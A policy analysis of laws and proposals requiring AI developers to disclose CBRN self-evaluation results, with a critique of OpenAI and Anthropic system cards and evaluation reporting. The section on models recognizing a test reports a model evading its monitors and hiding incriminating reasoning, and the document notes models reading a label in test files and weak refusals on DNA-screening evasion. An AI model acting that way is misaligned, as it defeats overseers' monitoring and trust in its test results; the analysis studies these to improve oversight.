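Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Because catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons, the results of CBRN self-evaluations belong in these summaries. But the law doesn't say which tests a company must run or how much detail a summary needs, so a company might comply with either forty pages on its biology tests or a single paragraph.

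A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not have to send that version to anyone, so California officials normally see no more of a release assessment than the public does.

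Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law requires a summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" (quoted in Kodama and Chen), which the developer chooses. On the three-month schedule, staff could use a dangerous new model for nearly three months before officials received a summary that covered it. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests the better approach of issuing a new report whenever a company puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. Details about insider threats would stay confidential.

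New York has copied both duties, with DIGIT receiving the internal-use summaries. Illinois also requires published reports, which its yearly outside audits will cover.

The EU's Code of Practice gives officials a full account and the public much less. A company that has signed the Code must assess CBRN risk for each model the Code covers and give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe its evaluations, their results and its safeguards. It must also include samples of the model's test outputs so that officials can judge some of them directly. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The company publishes a shortened version if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out of that version commercial secrets and anything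 that would weaken its safeguards.

| | What the company discloses | To whom | When | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: transparency report | Summary of risk assessments and results (large developers) | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California and New York: internal-use summary | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | State officials, in confidence | Normally every three months | Detail, since only a summary is due |
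| Illinois: transparency report | Much the same as in California | The public | By release | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code: Model Report | Evaluations, results, safeguards and the reasons for release | The AI Office, in confidence | By the model's arrival on the EU market, with a short extension in some cases | Only what national security law requires |

Independent biologists can criticize a published summary, and rival companies can learn from it. The AI Office can study a test that no company would publish in full, but outsiders have to trust that it does so competently.

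### Moran's CBRN clause

Moran's bill, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to report a dangerous capability within seven days, even if nobody had misused it. The requirement covers capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of CBRN or explosive weapons. It applies only if the model provides uplift to people who would not otherwise have such capabilities and the result is serious enough to endanger national security or public safety.

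Each part of this test is open to dispute. The bill does not specify a baseline for measuring uplift. If every company used last year's model, small improvements could add up to a large danger without ever triggering a report. The state laws partly avoid this problem because their baseline excludes other AI models.

The bill is also unclear about how to treat a model that can guide a novice through making a toxin when its filters are removed, but refuses in the version on sale. The 2024 proposed rule counted such a model as dangerous. Moran's clause uses the word "capabilities", which suggests the same answer, but a company could argue that a model provides no uplift if nobody can get it to answer. The Secretary of Commerce could and should settle this in guidelines, because filters can fail and thieves can remove them from a stolen copy.

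The biggest difference from the 2023 order is that Moran's bill would require companies to report only dangerous findings. A company whose tests found no serious uplift would not have to report anything, so officials could not tell whether it had tested thoroughly, tested badly or not tested at all. The Secretary could inspect its records, but would need a reason to do so. Under the 2023 clause, officials would have learned about poor tests as well as dangerous results.

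### Transparency reports in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require transparency reports nationwide. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would have to describe a model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments before or at release. This would go further than California, where smaller frontier developers can leave out their risk assessments. Developers could redact a broad range of information, including the mechanisms they use to prevent risks.

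Licensed independent verification organizations would have access at any time to the largest companies' unredacted materials, which the public could not see. If one of them concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

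The bill lets officials act on an alarming test result, which the state laws mostly do not. California can require a company to summarize a test showing that its model provides dangerous uplift, but SB 53 does not let the state stop the model's release.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

AI companies have drafted their own disclosure rules. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, would require large developers to publish a system card for each new model and whenever they add a substantial new capability to an existing one. The card would summarize the model's tests, the results and any safeguards required. Developers could withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and anything whose disclosure would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, but they would have to identify and briefly justify each omission.

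California enacted a similar arrangement two months later. Anthropic was already publishing system cards, so the proposal would have required little change from it while obliging its rivals to publish them too. The framework has no confidential filing for officials. If a company removed its entire biology section on grounds of public safety, nobody outside the company could tell whether the removal was necessary.

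OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint combines published transparency reports with government testing. Companies would evaluate their models for CBRN and other severe risks, and CAISI would conduct its own mandatory evaluation before release. In a clause-by-clause review, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release and that a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop its test methods with the companies it was testing.

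The institute objects that a company would write its own framework and report and decide what to redact. The proposed annual audit would not check whether the report was complete. The institute suggests a standard list of contents, an official to settle disputes over redactions, and a confidential unredacted copy for a regulator. The unredacted copy is the most useful of these, because officials cannot challenge a redaction if they don't know what it covers. Congress could add this requirement to the FRONTIER Act without changing what companies publish.

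Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic went much further than it had in 2025 with a new framework, which the institute describes as a testing regime modelled on aviation. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Self-evaluations would then matter less as final evidence of safety, but officials would still need them to decide what to test.

### When officials would hear of a result

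A hypothetical case shows how much the timing varies. On May 4, biologists at a large company find that an unreleased model reliably corrects mistakes in a procedure for growing a pathogen. Staff start using the model for their own work on May 18, and the company releases it worldwide on July 20. In the table, each proposal is treated as law, the company has signed the EU Code, and quarterly summaries are due at the end of June.

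| Rule | When officials could first learn of the result |
|---|---|
| Moran's bill | May 11, if the capability poses a serious risk |
| California and New York | End of June, if the result features in the internal-use summary; otherwise July 20, in the published report |
| FRONTIER Act | The same dates, but from a summary sent to a federal official |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Before July 20, if CAISI's own tests find the capability |
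| EU Code | July 20, in the Model Report |
| Anthropic's 2025 framework | July 20, in the published system card |
| 2024 proposed rule | Probably August, in answers to questions sent after the July 15 notice |

Only the disclosure under Moran's bill would clearly reach officials before the company's staff began using the model. The EU Model Report would be the most informative of these documents, but it would arrive on the day the model became publicly available in Europe. The AI Office can ask for information earlier if it knows what to ask about.

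The published reports would also come too late for outsiders to influence the release. They would mainly affect the next model, as critics pointed out weak tests and the company decided whether to improve them.

### Government testing before release

CAISI already tests models for the five leading American developers. The tests cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so evaluators can examine the underlying abilities. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations with a staff of fewer than 200. But the arrangement is voluntary, has no basis in statute and gives the government no power to block a release.

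It also gives the public little information. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. If CAISI found that a model gave far more help with a toxin than its developer had announced, the public might never learn of the discrepancy.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to build a separate, classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold, and their developers may then offer the government up to 30 days of early access. The order never mentions CBRN weapons. It also rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

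The administration settled the details in August but released few of them. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not say how the government would report results or which metrics it would use. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies cannot really refuse, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The center often criticizes Trump, but OpenAI did limit its next release two weeks later at the government's request.

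The order changes little for CBRN self-evaluations, because it gives officials access to a model but does not require the developer to hand over its own results. Officials may well ask for them, and the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about red-teaming. But a model that is dangerous in biology and unremarkable at hacking might never become a "covered" model.

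Classified benchmarks are also a poor replacement for self-reported results, because companies cannot use tests they are not allowed to see and independent scientists cannot check whether those tests measure anything useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's role in both helping to set the benchmarks and deciding which models meet them, and proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments. Some secrecy is hard to avoid for CBRN tests, since a good set of questions about nerve agents is itself sensitive, but the government could still publish what each test covers and how it sets the pass mark.

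### The case for disclosing results now

The simplest argument for interim disclosure is that official tests are a long way off and the companies' results already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology says the necessary work on methods and assessors will take years. It thinks Congress could set up the transparency part of OpenAI's blueprint fastest, because companies already publish transparency reports and California and the EU already have formats for them.

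Early results would also give people time to prepare. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a central coordinator that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass important reports to those who could defend against them. For example, if several companies found that their models were good at helping people order dangerous genetic material without attracting attention, the coordinator could warn the firms that make synthetic DNA, which could tighten their screening before the models went on sale. A company cannot easily arrange this alone, because it doesn't know what its rivals have found.

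Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to report evaluation results could discourage developers from rushing at the expense of safety. A manager who knows that officials will read the biology results may be less willing to release a model before the tests are finished. This effect depends on someone reading the results and on the company having to report tests that it skipped or cut short, and the 2023 clause would not have covered skipped tests.

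Interim disclosure might even speed up the development of official standards. CAISI's scientists could compare how different companies test for the same danger, identify which tests no longer distinguish between models, and build on the better tests. Without the disclosed results, they would have to start from what companies choose to publish.

### The case for waiting

Opponents can answer that a bad measurement may be worse than none. A company might report that its model failed a biology test that was too hard for any model to pass or had little to do with making a weapon. Officials without tests of their own could find this reassuring. They might also compare two companies' scores as if they came from the same test, and pressure the company that had tested more honestly.

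This is a good reason not to base a license or a fine on self-reported scores, but a weaker reason to keep the scores from officials, as long as companies also have to explain how they got them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is meant to make such explanations possible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three companies' reports with this standard. An interim rule could adopt such a reporting format long before anyone agrees on the tests themselves.

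The other objection is that published details may help attackers. If a report states that one model gives good advice on growing a pathogen while its rivals do not, a would-be terrorist knows which one to try. He could also use a list of the steps where the model failed to work out where he needed a human expert. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sorts information by how widely companies should share it. The Forum generally favors publishing the research question, the scientific field, an outline of the methods and the main findings, except findings that confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness.

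The exception is reasonable, but it means the public would be least likely to see the most important results. It also leaves the decision to the company, which has commercial reasons to find a result too sensitive to publish. A confidential filing with the government would deal with most of the problem, since the danger comes from publication.

Even confidential files carry some risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A single archive of every company's CBRN results would be a very attractive target. Officials could reduce the danger by collecting scores, methods and a few samples, and inspecting the most hazardous transcripts on the company's premises.

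Another argument for waiting is that the government should test models itself. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether frontier models are safe to release. Government testing would provide better evidence than a company's own claims. But a government that wants to vet models in a year or two still needs to know what current models can do, so this is an argument about what should follow interim disclosure.

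### Ending an interim rule

Under the 2023 order, the interim disclosure requirement would have ended once NIST developed its guidance. This was a weak trigger because the order did not require the guidance to be useful for measuring biological risk, so a short document of general advice might have been enough. Companies could then have reported only the results of tests based on that advice, and stopped reporting more revealing tests of their own.

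Ending the rule separately for each type of weapon would be safer. Official tests for biological weapons may be ready years before those for radiological ones, partly because companies have done more work on biological tests. For each type, Congress could keep the rule in force until CAISI had published a method, outside scientists had reviewed it, and CAISI or a licensed evaluator had the staff to apply it to every new frontier model. A classified cyber benchmark would satisfy none of these conditions for CBRN risk.

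A fixed end date for an interim disclosure duty is simpler and puts pressure on the agency to finish, but agencies often miss deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the government still had no settled definition of the cyber incidents companies must report. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that agencies publish official hazard levels for AI, including for weapons of mass destruction, within six months. If Congress ended an interim duty on the same schedule and the agencies were late, officials would stop receiving the companies' results and have nothing to replace them.

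With no end date, the interim rule could become permanent by default. Companies would get used to the forms, officials would come to depend on the companies' tests, and few people would feel any urgency to fund better ones. The 2024 proposed rule was already moving toward permanent disclosure within a year of the order. Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's 2025 framework do not treat disclosure as temporary.

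Permanent disclosure would be harmful only if the government never had other evidence to rely on. A developer will usually know its model better than any visiting evaluator, and the EU requires Model Reports even though the AI Office can run its own tests. Congress could make the filing duty permanent and require CAISI to report every year on which CBRN risks it can test for itself, which it cannot, and what closing the gap would cost.

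## What published CBRN self-evaluations can and cannot show

A duty to disclose test results is only as useful as the tests. Developers use several kinds of tests, which differ greatly in how much they show about whether someone could really make a weapon.

### Question sets, red-teaming and uplift trials

The simplest test is a question set, or benchmark. The model answers dozens or hundreds of questions, for example about why a laboratory procedure failed, and the developer usually compares its score with that of human experts. Repeating the test on every new model takes little effort, so trends are easy to see. But a question set mostly measures knowledge, and building a weapon also takes materials, equipment, practical skill and months of work without getting caught.

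In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might. They can follow up on vague answers and may notice dangers that no prewritten question covers. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are and how long they have, so another team could reach a different conclusion about the same model.

A controlled uplift trial comes closest to measuring what officials want to know, because it compares people who have the model with people who do not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that researchers often assign participants to the two groups at random. Even with random assignment, the task has to be a harmless stand-in, and volunteers working for a few days may not resemble a determined attacker.

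Uplift trials also need many participants. The background section's hypothetical trial, with 40 volunteers in each group, found an uplift of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about -4 to +34 points, so the model might have made no difference or a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, the researchers would need nearly 140 people in each group.

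No single test covers every step of an attack. Suppose an attacker has to complete five independent steps and has a 50% chance at each, which gives about a 3% chance of completing all five. A model that made one step certain would double the overall chance to about 6%. If the attacker had no chance at one of the other steps, the same help would make no difference. A test of only the step the model helps with would give the same result in both cases.

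### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) assesses biological and chemical risk at two levels. "High" concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and "Critical" concerns an expert pursuing a new one. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI placed the model at High.

The table shows seven of the tests. For the first three, the figure in brackets counts every refusal or evasive answer as correct, so that these responses do not hide the model's knowledge. For the last four, the table gives the better result where OpenAI tested two versions of the model.

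| Test | Level | Astra's score | Threshold | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions about published laboratory procedures | High | 41% (45%) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 63% (90%) | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished procedures | High | 48% (63%) | 36% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs |
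| Predicting which variants of a viral shell will assemble | Critical | 0.528 | 0.600 | Internal and outside expert advice |
| Predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
| Predicting laboratory measurements of viruses entering cells | Critical | 0.45 | 0.75 | Same |
| Predicting the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | Critical | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 | Same, plus a statistical baseline |

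Astra passed one of the three High thresholds outright and a second after the adjustment for refusals. It passed none of the Critical thresholds. All four Critical tests use harmless proxies. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. On the viral shell test, Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert baselines come from small samples. The 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best score, so one more excellent scientist in the group could have moved the threshold noticeably.

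The company also described outside testing by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Astra scored 57.8% on a set of virology questions, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of highly specialized biology. Astra also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of whether an agent can get around the screening of DNA orders, but SecureBio's experts doubted the answer would be efficient or reliable in practice.

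OpenAI withheld the full version of its safeguards report and the three attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, though it showed the scenarios to selected third parties.

### Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic divides the risk in a similar way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside evaluators contributed to the risk decision.

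Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that, for the version released in November, Fable is available to everyone and has strong protections in biology, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. A test of Mythos is therefore better evidence of what the model can do, while a test of Fable is better evidence of what a member of the public could get from it.

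The November system card describes exercises in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks, in one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

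These figures suggest a lot of uplift, but they rely on participants' estimates of how they would have done without the model, which may be wrong. A control group would give a better answer. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and saving someone thirteen days is much less alarming if their plan would probably fail. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and computational analysis but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

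Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these cards, agreed with the decision not to place the model at CB-2 but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it. This objection applies less to OpenAI, which publishes a number for each test, though it does not base the rating on any single number.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main risk categories cover biological and chemical capabilities but not radiological or nuclear weapons. All of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level concern biology. The two companies' cards are therefore not full CBRN assessments.

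### The frameworks behind the thresholds

A company's thresholds normally come from a safety framework it writes itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

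The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

The companies were particularly weak on thresholds. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an official cannot easily show that it broke the promise.

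Copying rivals would help companies less with risk analysis and evaluation than with other problems. In risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, a company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, it would have scored only 28%. Companies can adopt internal audit systems from banks, but apparently none of them yet has a good way to set a limit on the risk from a model.

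Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They scored what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, and some of the scoring was subjective. The benchmark was also partly their own, because it builds on a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. The low totals therefore matter less than the specific gaps, which readers can check against the quotations.

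Companies can also revise their thresholds. The study found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision may well be an improvement, since the tests and the science keep changing, but officials can judge it only if the company supplies the old wording, the new wording and the results under both.

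### The STREAM standard

The system cards would be easier to judge if companies described their tests in the same way. Researchers from organizations including GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford designed the STREAM reporting standard for this purpose, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers question sets on chemical and biological risks but gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

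The checklist has 28 questions in six groups, although some are alternatives to each other. For example, a company that used human graders does not have to explain how an automated grader worked.

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test relates to, what result would show that a model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question with the model's response
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, who wrote the grading criteria, and who or what marked the answers
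- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards, and what it did to get the best performance
- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how people performed and how the company recruited them, or why a human comparison would not work
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what would have proved it wrong, how long it had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

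*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a model example for each criterion and a three-page template for companies to fill in. In an invented example, a company could report that its baseline was fifteen virologists, recruited from eight universities and paid by the hour, who had six hours and internet access but no AI, and scored 31% on average. This would describe the baseline much better than "the model outperformed experts", because a reader could question whether six hours was enough.

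As an example, the next table informally marks OpenAI's entry for TroubleshootingBench against nine of the criteria. It leaves out grading procedures, elicitation, performance statistics and interpretation, which a company can describe once for all its tests.

| Criterion | What the entry contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | The ability to correct errors that depend on hands-on laboratory knowledge | Yes |
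| Result that would rule the capability in or out | An "indicative" threshold of 36.4%, without stating what follows from passing it | Partly |
| Sample question and response | The kind of error involved, but no full question or response | No |
| Number of questions | 156, based on 52 procedures | Yes |
| Type of question and scoring method | Short answers; no scoring method | Partly |
| Origin and quality of the grading criteria | Scientists wrote the questions and other experts reviewed them; nothing specific on the criteria | Partly |
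| Human sample and recruitment | 12 independent experts with PhDs; no details of recruitment | Partly |
| Human scores and differences from the model's test | The 80th percentile only | Partly |
| How the experts were tested | No time limit, tools or incentives given | No |

With half a mark for each partial answer, the entry gets 4.5 out of 9. It is fairly good on what the test contains but weak on the human comparison, on which the threshold depends entirely. A score of 36.4% would mean something quite different if the experts had an hour each and no reference books than if they had a week and access to a library.

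STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a useless test well. The description would at least help a biologist see that the test was useless.

### Conflicts of interest

Developers set and mark their own tests, and companies in other industries have abused that kind of freedom. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. These cases don't show that AI companies do the same, but they are good reasons not to rely on a company's word.

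OpenAI said that it was considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and its tacit knowledge test after Astra passed the thresholds for both, with refusals counted for tacit knowledge. Astra already has the High rating that these tests inform, which is a possible innocent explanation for a move that looks suspicious at first. OpenAI also retired two Critical-level tests on which Astra had scored very badly, so it was giving up reassuring results as well as worrying ones.

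Outside testing is the best way to address this doubt. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's next flagship model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test on evading DNA screening when the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests were switched off. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection, and OpenAI fixed it before release.

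The outside evaluators still depended on OpenAI. SecureBio chose its own methods, but it got access on October 26, had to give preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13. The model came out on November 17, about 16 working days after access began. The EU's code of practice recommends 20. An evaluator that expects to be invited back may also hesitate to embarrass the developer, as METR acknowledged in its work on the Hugging Face breach.

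### Scores that understate what a model can do

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. The most obvious reason for such a failure is that the model refuses to answer. On OpenAI's 60 questions about tacit knowledge, the published percentages imply that Astra got 38 right, refused or sidestepped 16 and got 6 wrong. Its score was 63% if refusals count as failures, 90% if they count as successes and 86% if the company excludes them. Only the first figure is below the threshold of 80%.

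The usual remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its Critical tests, and that version did slightly better than the released model at predicting how viruses enter cells but slightly worse at predicting protein function. A sensible developer would report results for both versions.

The format of a test can also hide ability. In one of the retired tests, the model had to predict which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model was not told this. Astra scored 0%, while its less capable predecessor scored 7.6%. If the test rewarded choosing only the right protein, a model that knew there was one could have scored about 20% by guessing, so the zero is probably weak evidence about Astra's ability in biology. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a label left in the test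 files, which is one reason OpenAI dropped the test.

Teams in Anthropic's exercises reported significant operational problems with products and tools, which might have reduced the uplift they got from the model. A patient attacker could find ways around such problems.

For these reasons, a high score is usually better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that the model lacks it. The main exception is when the model was already exposed to the answers. Companies guard against this by using unpublished data, as OpenAI did for TroubleshootingBench and several of its Critical tests.

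### Models that may recognize a test

A model might also deliberately do badly on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without getting caught. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning in its chain of thought, the working text that monitors read.

This shows an ability, but there is no evidence that Astra used it in the biology tests. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sandbagging becomes less reassuring as models get better at hiding it.

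Companies can partly address this problem by comparing several versions of a model and investigating any that does unexpectedly badly on one dangerous subject. They can also compare the test scores with what experts achieve when they use the model for ordinary research. If a model is very good at designing harmless proteins but does very badly on a similar task in a safety test, the discrepancy needs explaining. Companies should therefore report surprising drops in performance, including ones that make the model look safer.

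### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI's High and Critical levels seem similar to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, respectively, but the companies use different tests and judgments to assign them. A regulator could not conclude from the labels that two models were equally dangerous.

Even tests with the same name may differ. Both companies' September cards include a test of predicting how a viral shell assembles, but the data, tools and scoring could vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a published set of questions about laboratory procedures, which OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who missed it might think OpenAI's model was weaker than a rival's.

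An outside evaluator can solve much of this by giving every model the same test. SecureBio plots virology scores for models from several companies on one chart. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores, and the versions of Astra scored about 59% to 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Those figures exclude questions that a model refused, so they can be used to compare the models' knowledge but not how much help a user would get.

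Working scientists scored only about a fifth on the test, so the test may measure a breadth of knowledge that no single project requires. A model that scores three times as high as the scientists is not necessarily three times as useful in a laboratory.

New tests make companies' evaluations even less consistent. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, a model predicts the outcome of 21 unpublished experiments. Another grades new methods in computational biology, and the third simulates laboratory work on harmless organisms. Companies should be free to try such ideas, and a rule that fixed the list of tests would soon be out of date. A common format for describing tests, along with a few shared tests, would preserve that freedom and still let officials compare models.

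### What is too dangerous to publish

The case for secrecy is strongest for the content of the tests. A set of good questions about a weapon is sensitive even without answers, and transcripts of a model's best responses might be more sensitive.

Scores alone can help an attacker choose a model, and a published scenario can alert a malicious reader to a pathogen or method they had not considered. OpenAI cited such information hazards when it withheld its attack scenarios.

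Small details may be harmless separately and dangerous together, and the person deciding what to publish cannot know what every reader already knows. A company can release a withheld table later, but it cannot take back one that thousands of people have copied. This favors withholding a detail from the public when experts are unsure whether it is safe to publish.

Once test questions are online, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test worthless. That risk would justify keeping the questions private even if the subject were harmless.

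But security concerns justify withholding much less than companies sometimes leave out. No attacker benefits from knowing how a company recruited its experts, how many times it ran a test or whether its staff disagreed about the result. Most of the STREAM checklist covers information of this sort. A company that omits it should have to give a reason other than security.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body in the model report. The statement should specify what the body checked, whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion and what the body could not assess, because simply confirming that it had received the details would be of little use.

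Delaying publication can also make disclosure safer. SecureBio privately reported GPT-6.2's weak refusals to OpenAI in October and published them on December 2, after the company had fixed the problem. The public learned about the safeguard failure without getting a chance to exploit it. A confidential annex could work the same way, with officials seeing the problem at once and everyone else reading about it later.

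### What an interim disclosure would tell a regulator

An official who received complete results from every developer would quickly learn which dangers the companies test for and which they neglect. After two filings like the September cards, the official would have reason to ask about radiological and nuclear weapons. The official could also compare one company's scores across models, check whether a threshold had moved just before a model would have crossed it, and learn how much time outside evaluators had.

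With raw files, officials could answer some of these questions much better than they can from public documents. They could use the marks for each question to recalculate a score with refusals counted differently. With outside evaluators' preliminary findings, they could have asked on October 30, eighteen days before a model's release, why it had stopped refusing a dangerous request. Officials would not learn of that exchange if developers had to disclose only final results, because the final version of the model refused every time.

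The filings would not show how likely an attack was. That also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what skills and materials they have, and whether the police or a supplier would stop them, none of which a developer can measure. Low scores would not prove that a model was safe to release either, because evaluations can miss a capability in many ways.

Officials could still act sensibly on imperfect results. A high score on a good test would justify stronger safeguards or an urgent outside evaluation, even if nobody could say exactly how much the risk had risen. After a low score, officials should ask how hard the company had tried to get a higher one.
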